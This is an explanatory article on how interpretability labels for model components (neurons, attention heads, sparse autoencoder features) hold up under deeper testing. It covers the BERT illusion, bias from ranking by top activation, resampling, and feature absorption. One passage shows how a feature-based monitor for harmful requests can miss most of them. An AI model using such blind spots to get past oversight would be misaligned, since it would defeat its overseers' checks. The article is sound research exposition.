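# How deeper investigation changes verdicts about what parts of an AI model do

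## What does it mean to say what a part of a model does?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It involves examining the numbers a network computes between input and output, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs and outputs themselves. Much of the work is labelling. A researcher or a language model picks out one part of a network, of any size, and writes a short description of what it does, such as "detects song titles" or "copies names". The part is called a *component* and the description a *label*. An investigation of the label ends in a *verdict*, a statement of what the component does, on which inputs, and with how much confidence.

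Oversight of AI systems may come to depend on such verdicts, and a wrong "harmless" label can leave a dangerous behaviour in place after people have stopped looking for it. If a part is wrongly labelled "dangerous", developers may spend their effort suppressing it even though the model needs it for ordinary work.

### The parts of a language model

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads the numbers and adds to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), explains that the list at any depth is the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the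 layers have added so far. Researchers can therefore study one contribution at a time.

The smallest component is a *weight*, a number set by training that the network multiplies other numbers by. A *neuron* uses many weights to compute a weighted sum of the list of numbers for a token, adds a constant and, in the simplest version, turns any negative result into zero. The result is the neuron's *activation* on that token, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is clearly above zero. GPT-4 labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, "days of the week" as part of a project covering some 300,000 neurons. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited the project in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

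An *attention head* moves information between tokens. At each position, it divides its attention among the tokens available to it and copies information from those with the largest shares. One well-known kind is called a "previous-token copier" because it always attends to the token one step back.

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. Suppose a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later repeats "Harry". At the position of "Potter", a previous-token head records that the token before it was "Harry". At the second "Harry", an induction head in a later layer finds the position with that record and makes "Potter" a more likely prediction. The label for the pair might be "continues repeated sequences". According to Barez and colleagues, these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model with no neurons, but the mechanism is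 more complicated in larger models.

### More concepts than neurons

Many neurons stand for more than one thing. Some neurons in image models, for example, fire for both poetry and dice. Researchers call a component *polysemantic* when it responds to several unrelated things.

The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting concepts share neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, two concepts stored in one number. Suppose the concepts are "written in French" and "mentions a dog", and the network adds 1 for French and subtracts 1 for a dog. A later layer can then interpret +1 as French, −1 as a dog, and 0 as neither. The scheme fails only on French texts that mention dogs, where the two values cancel to 0. If each concept appears independently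 in 1% of texts, this happens in one text in 10,000, so sharing causes few errors when concepts are rare. The later layer must treat positive and negative values separately, because a purely linear readout recovers at most half of the variation in each concept, however rare the concepts are. A poor score on a simple linear test therefore does not show that a concept is absent.

Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. Polysemanticity can occur without superposition. If two concepts occupy one neuron each, rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Barez and colleagues also cite work that found polysemantic neurons in networks with enough neurons for every concept, and they treat superposition in large language models as unproven.

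If concepts lie along combinations of neurons, it makes sense to search for the combinations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a *feature*. In symbols, the autoencoder approximates the activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where b is a constant, dᵢ is the fixed direction belonging to feature i, and fᵢ(x) is that feature's activation, which is never negative. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total amount of feature activation, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero most of the time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such dictionaries on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 were active on a given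 token. One of them fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and has that as its label. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so as much as a third of it may lie outside the dictionary, where no feature label can reach it.

### Changing a component to see what happens

Watching a component fire shows what goes together with its activity. To learn what the activity causes, researchers interfere with it.

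*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field's methods, lists the usual variants: setting the activation to zero, to its average over a body of text, or to a value from some other input. The choice matters somewhat. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly better justified than zero, since zero is not a special value for the network.

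*Activation patching* is more selective than ablation. To find where a model keeps track of which landmark a sentence is about, an investigator runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one component's activations with the saved ones. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The investigator repeats this for other components. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so patching keeps the language and the type of question constant, whereas an ablation would disturb them along with everything else.

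The same control limits what a patching result means. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses any component that only signals that a country should come next, because both prompts need a country. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the results hold for the prompts in the experiment and imply nothing about other inputs.

### The usual quick procedure

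Most labels for neurons and features come from a much cheaper routine, with no intervention in it:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and record the component's activation on every token.
2. Rank the passages by their highest activation and keep the top few. These are the *top-activating examples*.
3. Mark the tokens on which the component fired.
4. Ask a person or a language model what the marked passages have in common. The answer becomes the label.

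The number of examples is small. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their features with passages from the top 20. For some labels in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave their labelling model five sentences per component. Some versions mix in passages with weaker activations. The method is attractive because it can cover millions of features, which is more than any team of people could read through.

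A description of what a feature represents is best treated as a hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues say this about their own first examples, then test separately whether the proposed concept is reliably present when the feature fires and whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

### Three claims in one label

A reader can take the label "days of the week" in at least three ways: that days of the week make the neuron fire, that the neuron causes the model to do something about days of the week, or that the neuron does nothing else. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

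The quick procedure addresses the claim about firing. Huang and colleagues interpret this claim strictly, so the neuron must fire on every input the label describes and on no others. A label can then fail because the neuron does not fire on an input it describes, or because the neuron fires on one it does not. "Days of the week" fails in both ways. The neuron fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in one about grocery shopping, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Top-activating examples are poorly suited to revealing the failure on "Thursday", because they never include passages on which the neuron does not fire.

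A claim about a feature's effects needs different evidence from a claim about what makes it fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and that pushes the model towards the concept of war when active. The two are related, as in trade wars and bidding wars, but someone who had read only the top-activating examples would have called it a business feature. To see how common this problem is, they amplified features in several models, let each model write, and had a judge model choose which of three sets of text matched the feature's label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of features in Google's Gemma-2 model, the judge was right about 49% of the time with labels written from top-activating examples, and about 56% with labels written from the words the feature makes more likely. Labels written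 from top-activating examples were generally better at describing what makes a feature fire.

A component can also track something faithfully while the model hardly relies on it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe the "sentiment neuron", a neuron in a text-predicting network whose activation followed the sentiment of the text. Other researchers later ablated it and found little change in the network's ability to detect sentiment. Even a large change would not have shown how the neuron contributed. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate causal relevance (interfering with the component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what operation the component performs). Several accounts of the role may fit the same change, so an investigator has to derive from each account where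 the effect should appear and what should stay the same.

The remaining claim is that a component does nothing else. This is the hardest claim to support, and I think it is the one people most naturally read into a short label.

 The difficulty is that the claim is negative, so testing it means looking at inputs on which nobody expects the component to matter. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, built a test of this kind for single weights, which can take part in many circuits at once. They ablate a weight everywhere, then restore it only at the tokens where the label says it matters, and measure

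recovery = (E_ablated − E_restored) / (E_ablated − E_intact)

where E is the model's prediction error. A recovery of 1 means that all the lost performance came back. Then they do the opposite and restore the weight only at the tokens where the label says it does not matter, which should bring back nothing. A label passes if the recovery is at least 0.75 in the one case and at most 0.25 in the other. It must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, since the label "always" would otherwise pass every time. The test covers when a weight matters, and leaves open what it contributes when it does.

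### Dimensions of investigation depth

*Investigation depth* is how demanding the tests of a label have been. It has several dimensions, and each exposes a different kind of mistake.

| Dimension | What investigators do | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| More inputs | Run the component on more text, and on other kinds of text | A meaning peculiar to one dataset, as with a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have three |
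| Full range of activation | Read examples of weak and middling activation as well as the strongest | A label that fits only the peaks |
| Held-out text | Test the label on text that nobody used to write or select it | A label that describes the sample and not the component |
| Interventions | Ablate, patch or amplify the component and compare the result with what the label predicts | Activity on which the model does not rely |
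| The model's errors | Check whether the account also predicts where the model goes wrong | A mechanism that covers only the successes |
| Proof | Derive a mathematical guarantee for every input in a stated set | Exceptions that no sample happened to contain |

Testing a label on held-out text is among the easiest of these checks, but it can still make a large difference. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found passing labels for 12% of the weights they sampled in Pythia-70m, a small language model, when they scored each label on the text used to write it. When they scored the labels on new text, the figure fell to 5%.

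An investigation can be thorough on one row and not on another. For example, someone can read thousands of examples and still know nothing about a component's effects, or run a careful intervention on prompts that are all alike. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish six levels of claim, from "some method can read this concept off the activations" up to "this account predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to", and caution that a claim at one level does not necessarily imply the next. Deeper investigation also takes money and time, and the rarer a component's other behaviour is, the more inputs an investigator has to check to find it.

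### What deeper study can do to a label

Further tests may *confirm* a label. Researchers ablated induction heads in small attention-only models and found that the models became worse at using earlier text, as the label implied. This result added causal evidence for the label without changing its wording.

Further tests may *narrow* a label. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron labeled "years 2000 and 2001" that fires only on "2000". Few passages in a large body of text contain "2001", so a small sample would probably not reveal the error. A test that deliberately includes "2001" would reveal it, and the label could then be corrected to "year 2000".

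Deeper investigation may *split* a verdict when one component turns out to need several labels. The neuron that fires for both poetry and dice is an example. An investigator who had seen it fire only for poetry would have had no reason to suspect that it also fires for dice.

Later work may also *replace* an earlier account. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks that learn group operations, a generalised form of arithmetic. Researchers published a detailed account of the algorithm in 2023. In 2024, a second team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that covers both.

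## Why can a neuron's strongest examples mislead?

The term "interpretability illusion" dates from 2021, when researchers at Google interpreted neurons in the language model BERT from their strongest examples, then repeated the procedure with different text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports that many neurons seemed to have one clear meaning in one collection of text and a different clear meaning in another.

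The main example is neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, whose strongest examples changed with the dataset even though the model stayed the same. On questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which suggests the label "song titles". On passages from Wikipedia, the strongest sentences began with a date and then described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. On novels, the strongest sentences described characters pulling something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

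To find out how common this was, the team ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT: the Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. BERT's last layer represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and the team treated each number as a neuron. For a given neuron and corpus, they took the ten sentences with the highest activation. Two annotators noted any pattern in each set of ten, meaning any property that at least three of the sentences shared.

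For comparison, the annotators also saw the ten strongest sentences for a *random direction* (a weighted sum of all 768 numbers, with weights chosen at random) and ten sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-ranked or picked at random.

| The ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
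|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Picked at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four corpora, though the sample is small. Bolukbasi and colleagues report 25 neurons, but their counts for each corpus also add up to 25, so the average may come from only a handful of neurons, each counted in several corpora.

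### Random directions do as well as neurons

The random directions are the most damaging part of the result. They are arbitrary mixtures of 768 numbers, and they produced patterns as often as neurons did, though there is no reason to think that such a mixture has a meaning in BERT. The test therefore gives no evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit, even though comparing only the 80% with the 14% would suggest that neurons carry meaning. The 80% shows that sentences at the far end of almost any direction resemble one another.

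This result is less surprising for BERT's last layer than it would be elsewhere, because the "neurons" in this experiment are positions in the residual stream, not neurons of the kind defined earlier. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* says that the theory of transformers gives such positions no special status. It also reports that trained models depart from the theory, and tentatively attributes this to the training algorithm. The result therefore applies less directly to the neurons defined earlier.

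The evidence from vision networks is mixed. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked at the images furthest along a random direction and found that they had as much in common as the images that most activated a single unit. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues instead counted how many distinct visual concepts matched some unit in a layer. They then rotated the layer, which mixes its units without changing what the network can compute, and the count fell as the rotation grew. So the units of a vision network can have a special status that people miss when they look only at the units' strongest images.

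The comparison with random directions is still a useful control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. Versions with some parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the corpora, to the way BERT arranges sentences, and to the annotators.

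Each corpus is a narrow slice of English. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, given only the 768 numbers BERT uses to represent it. A neuron's strongest Quora questions and its strongest sentences from novels therefore lie in different regions of BERT's representation space and may have nothing in common. Across all neurons and pairs of corpora, the activation ranges of the ten strongest examples from each corpus overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten from one corpus activated the neuron less than any of the ten from the other.

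That explains why patterns change between corpora, but not why there are patterns at all. For this, Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A **global concept** has a direction. Starting from any sentence and moving that way, one finds more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but it works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
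- A **local concept** is a cluster. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but no direction leads to steadily more of them.

Only a global concept would justify the unqualified label "this neuron detects mathematics". But the ten strongest sentences may share a topic in all three cases, because BERT places similar sentences near each other and the far end of a direction may happen to fall in a cluster of them.

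The team looked for concepts with a direction by sorting each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and counting how often each of 915 common words appeared in each group. Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, and two of those are a steady rise or fall, so chance would produce a steady trend 1.7% of the time. Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora, which is still far more than chance would produce. BERT seems to have some global directions, but most trends hold only for certain kinds of text. The words with the most trends included "can", "is" and "are", which an annotator is unlikely to pick out as the theme of ten sentences.

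The team tested the role of clusters by comparing the distances among the ten strongest sentences with the distances from each of the ten to its nearest neighbours in the corpus. The two sets of distances overlapped more where annotators had found a pattern (an average score of 0.026) than where they had not (0.010). The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are so low that it is hard to say how much of the illusion comes from clusters.

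A few unusual sentences also turn up at the top of many lists. Among the Quora questions, the 1% that lay farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. An annotator could easily label dozens of these neurons "song lyrics". But the illusion persisted when the team left out the most distant 1% or even 10% of the sentences.

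One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, so some patterns may depend more on the annotator than on the sentences.

Nanda, in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, explains the result by superposition instead. On this account, a neuron partly overlaps with many features, and its strongest examples show whichever well-aligned feature is common in the corpus. Songs and dates would then both drive neuron 221. If clusters explain the result, the neuron's strongest sentences may share these topics by accident. The annotation results fit either explanation. Adding a mention of a song to sentences from all four corpora could distinguish them, because if a song feature overlaps with the neuron, the mention should raise the neuron's activation in every corpus.

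### Selection by rank

Even in one well-mixed corpus, ranking sentences by activation can hide most of what a neuron does. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 sentences. The 50 that activate it most strongly are about songs, and the other 950 are about dates. The top ten are all about songs, so the neuron gets the label "songs", which is right for 5% of the sentences it fires on. Reading the top 50 would not change the label, and neither would using a larger corpus. If the neuron fired on 10,000 sentences in the same proportions, the top ten would be the strongest 0.1% of them instead of the strongest 1%.

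In a corpus without songs, the top ten for this neuron would all be about dates. To an investigator who tried both corpora, this neuron's meaning would seem to change, much as neuron 221's did, although it fires for the same two topics throughout. Ten sentences picked at random from the 1,000 would almost certainly include some about dates, but about 60% of the time they would include none about songs. Random examples are therefore better used alongside the strongest ones than instead of them.

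*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a real neuron like this in the image classifier ResNet-50. It fires most strongly on snow and skiing, and less strongly on dog-like animals. Another neuron in the same layer fires mostly on birds, at different levels for different kinds, so a label based on its top images would be too narrow but not misleading.

Oikarinen and Weng also measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest examples. They set each neuron in the network to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. The 15 images that activated a neuron most, which are all that one existing labelling method uses, accounted for 0.258% of the neuron's total effect on average. The strongest 10% of images accounted for 31%, and the strongest half for 77%. A top-15 image has about nine times the effect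 of a typical one, but 15 images are such a small share of the collection that nearly all of the effect comes from the rest.

In preliminary experiments for *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa and colleagues found that a vision network used several ranges of activation in its decisions, which counts against the idea that weak activations are mostly noise. Some of the mismatch between strong and weak examples may, however, come from the choice of images. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), Oikarinen and Weng noticed that their labels fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but that the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different concepts. They found this somewhat expected, since a collection may not contain enough pictures of a specific concept to fill the top 5%.

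Similar evidence comes from language models. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly news stories activated individual neurons in Meta's model Llama. One neuron had middling activations on stories about computer chips and higher ones on stories that mixed technology with business, such as pricing plans for wireless internet. They show only three short extracts for each level, so this is only an illustration. Their interventions are stronger evidence. To suppress a concept, they altered neurons only when the activation fell in that concept's usual range. This damaged other concepts less than masking the neurons completely, by up to 25 percentage points.

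### Neurons tied to a single token

The illusion may not affect some neurons, because researchers can identify them without ranking any text. A *next-token neuron* has output weights that closely match one token, so when it fires, the model is more likely to predict that token. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied such neurons in the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. They argue that a next-token neuron, such as one tied to "go", is more likely than most to behave consistently across contexts. Their prompts came from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing, and each set of strongest prompts came from at least two parts of the collection.

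The argument is good for claims about a neuron's effects, since the label comes from the neuron's weights, but weaker for claims about what makes it fire. The neuron for "number" fires when the next word is part of a ranking, as in "debuted at number one", and when the next word completes a phrase like "passport number". Different attention heads activate it in the two cases. Neo and colleagues add that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text, and that they did not study weaker activations.

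### Resampling the data

Labels depend on the data an investigator happens to use, and so do the scores that researchers give to labels, as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found. One response is to measure how strong the dependence is and report several candidate labels where it is large. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for vision models with the *bootstrap*, a standard statistical technique. They start from any labelling program that picks, from a fixed list, the concept that best matches a neuron on a collection of images. The procedure is:

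1. Pick images at random from the collection, allowing repeats, until the new collection is as large as the original.
2. Run the labelling program on the new collection and record the winning concept.
3. Do this 100 times.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, add concepts to a set until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that this set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the list, and that its true match with the neuron, over all the images that might have been in the collection, beats every other concept's by at least some margin Δ. A match measured on a limited number of images is always slightly off. As long as no concept's match is off by more than Δ/2, the right concept still wins the run. For common measures of match, the probability p that a run goes wrong satisfies

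p ≤ |C| · exp(−Δ²n / 4Q²)

where |C| is the number of concepts on the list, n is the number of images and Q is a constant that depends on the measure. More images and a wider margin make errors rarer, and a longer list makes them more common.

If a set covers 95 runs but leaves out the right concept, that concept won at most five runs, so at least 95 went wrong, which is very unlikely when p is small. The published limit is more cautious than this reasoning requires. For a set that covers exactly 95 runs, the limit equals the probability that at most four runs go wrong, which is about 95% if p is 2% but only 44% if p is 5%.

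The guarantee is hard to quantify for a real neuron because nobody knows Δ. The calculation also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same original images. If those images are unrepresentative, every run is affected.

Yan and colleagues tried the procedure with two labelling programs, CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection, on three vision models. The table gives the average share of runs that produced the most frequent concept, and the average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of runs.

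| Vision model | CLIP-Dissect: share of runs | CLIP-Dissect: concepts needed | Network Dissection: share of runs | Network Dissection: concepts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.11 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.93 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.61 | 27.8% | 6.99 |

Neither program is consistently more stable than the other. For ConvNeXt-Base, a single label from Network Dissection would usually have been different if the investigator had drawn slightly different images. In a test with CLIP-Dissect and a list of 1,198 concepts, checking for this with 100 resampled runs added only about 30% to the computing time, because the program computes the activations once and reuses them. With 20,000 concepts, the resampling took longer than computing the activations.

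A stable label can still be wrong. Resampling the Quora questions would probably keep giving "song titles" for neuron 221, since every new collection would still consist of Quora questions. The invented neuron would be labeled "songs" in practically every run, because each resample of its 1,000 sentences would contain about 50 on songs, and these would still be the strongest examples. That neuron also breaks the assumption behind the guarantee, unless the list includes "songs or dates" as a single concept. The bootstrap addresses only chance variation within one collection. Finding the dates requires examples from further down the ranking or a second corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend always using several corpora.

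## Do sparse autoencoder features stay clean on closer inspection?

Sparse autoencoders appealed to researchers partly because many neurons are polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. No short label fits such a neuron. An autoencoder can have far more features than the layer has neurons, so in principle every concept could get its own feature.

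### What the training rewards

Training minimises a loss, the sum of the squared reconstruction error and the penalty on total feature activation. If x̂ is the reconstruction of the activations x, the standard loss is

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The researcher chooses the constant λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Each feature's direction usually has a fixed length of one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller, without changing the reconstruction. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each token.

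Researchers expected clean features because any one text involves only a few of the concepts a model knows, so a description of the activations that uses few items at a time has a good chance of picking out those concepts. But the loss measures only reconstruction error and feature activity, not whether a feature corresponds to a concept. A less natural set of features has a lower loss if it reconstructs the activations equally well with less activity.

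### Features across their whole range

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. Many neurons look clean only at their highest activations, so the team examined features at every strength of activation.

One of these features fires on Arabic script, which a program can recognise from its characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share rose with the strength of the activation, from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% above an activation of 5. Someone who read only the strongest examples would see almost nothing but Arabic script and could miss that the feature also fires weakly on other text.

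Bricken and colleagues suggest that inconsistent weak activations may mean a feature's direction is slightly off, so it also responds weakly to other things. In a one-layer model, these weak responses matter less than you would expect from how many there are, because a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, and most of this feature's total activation came from Arabic script. Ablating the feature also made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, both where the feature was strongly active and where it was about half as active. I would therefore keep the label but drop the claim that the feature fires only on Arabic script.

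A feature for DNA sequences at first seemed to have the same fault. At weaker activations, it often fired on text that was not classed as DNA by a simple program that looked for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. But the feature's label was fine, and the program's test was too narrow. In nearly all the examples of disagreement that the team displayed, the text was DNA that the program had missed, for instance because the sequence contained spaces.

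The team chose these features because they were easy to test. To check a broader sample, one author scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 meant "quite interpretable", and 0 meant the annotator could not even guess at a label. Strong activations fitted the labels better than weak ones.

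### Specificity and sensitivity

The Arabic feature also had gaps. In a random sample of text, it failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and a second Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Like the "days of the week" neuron's failure on "Thursday", a gap of this kind never shows up among examples on which the feature fires. Two measures keep the two kinds of error apart:

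- **Specificity** is the share of the inputs on which a feature fires that contain the concept.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of the inputs containing the concept on which the feature fires.

Machine-learning papers usually call these precision and recall. (In medical statistics, "specificity" has a different meaning.)

Suppose a feature has the label "harmful requests", and an investigator knows the true category of each of 100,000 passages:

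| | Harmful request | Other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 297 | 3 | 300 |
| Feature silent | 703 | 98,997 | 99,700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The specificity is 297/300, or 99%, and the sensitivity is 297/1,000, or about 30%. The top 20 examples will probably all be harmful requests. Someone who reads all 300 passages on which the feature fires will find three false positives and none of the 703 misses. Reading silent passages at random doesn't help much either, because only 0.7% of them are harmful requests, so a sample of 100 would contain none about half the time. Overall accuracy is 99.3% because most text is not a harmful request, but a monitor built on this feature would miss seven harmful requests in ten. To find that out, an investigator has to collect examples of harmful requests and check how often the feature fires on them.

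### New text for old features

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, automated this. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it fired. Ten were the strongest examples, and five came from a sample weighted towards stronger activations. They then asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write ten new passages like these. The feature's sensitivity score is the fraction of the new passages on which it fires.

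The language model received no label for the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically written label made the new text less likely to activate the feature, apparently because such labels are often too general. Leaving the label out also makes a low score easier to interpret, since a vague label cannot have caused it.

The main test used a dictionary of about a million features for Google's Gemma-2-2B. Of the features tested, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a language model could use the label to predict quite accurately where the feature fires. Among these, 82 fired on five or fewer of their ten new passages, and 23 on two or fewer. Some of the 82 may be due to bad luck, because a feature that fires on 80% of suitable passages would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 23.

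To check whether the new passages were just poor imitations, annotators compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with real examples for that feature, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of these passages "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated the feature.

So about 6% of the well-labelled features had a serious gap, but the test was lenient in some ways. It excluded features that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when the team shortened their examples. These two filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries, including rare features that may matter most to someone looking for unusual behaviour.

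Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. The decline remained after the team controlled for how often features fire, and it also appeared in smaller dictionaries of seven different designs.

The labels of the 82 features usually described the text on which the features fired fairly well, but the features did not fire on all text of that kind. Some of these failures are harmless. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), which tests whether features stay active when the text is paraphrased, points out that a rare feature may represent a particular wording, in which case it should stop firing when the wording changes. In a TopK autoencoder, a feature can also stop firing because its activation falls just below the k largest, so the paper treats a high share of such near misses as a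 warning sign.

### Features with holes in them

One cause of low sensitivity is well understood. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, to read a word's first letter from Gemma-2-2B's activations, then looked for features that did the same. One feature fired on most words that begin with S, and its top examples would support the label "starts with S". But it did not fire on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word.

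A different feature, for variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with the probe's, about a fifth as much as the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Ablating it on "short" sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, and no other feature had a comparable effect. When the team first removed the part of the feature along the probe's direction, ablating the rest made no significant difference. The "short" feature had replaced the main feature on this word, an effect Chanin and colleagues call *feature absorption*.

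The loss explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, and the model's activations on "short" contain one unit of each. There are two ways to reconstruct them exactly:

- Both features fire with an activation of 1. The total activation is 2.
- The "short" feature points halfway between the two directions and fires alone. Its activation has to be √2, so the total is about 1.41.

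The loss on other S-words is the same either way, so the second arrangement has the lower loss overall. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *C²R* and show that TopK has the same bias, because the second arrangement uses one fewer of the k places. Shi and colleagues caution that such a calculation compares particular arrangements and does not prove that the best possible dictionary contains absorption. But Chanin and colleagues also saw absorption happen in training, using artificial data made from four known concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one concept occurred only alongside another, the feature for the more general concept stopped firing wherever the specific one was present.

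Absorption makes two feature labels inaccurate. "Starts with S" is too broad, because the feature misses "short" and perhaps other S words, and a reader can't guess these exceptions from the label. The "short" feature also carries spelling information, which its label omits.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. They calculated its rate by dividing the number of absorbed cases by the number of words the probe classified correctly. According to Shi and colleagues, average rates reached about 35%, with higher rates in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. The true figure could be higher, because the measure counts only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly takes over. It could also be lower, because the team set the thresholds by hand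 and did not estimate how often the measure counts a case that is not absorption. These rates are for spelling features, and the rate for a "harmful requests" feature may be different.

### Splitting and merging

A larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. This is called *feature splitting*. In one Gemma-2-2B dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Both labels are correct, and the researchers do not consider this kind of splitting a problem in itself. But it would be a mistake to treat either feature as the only one for L, because ablating it would leave the other in place.

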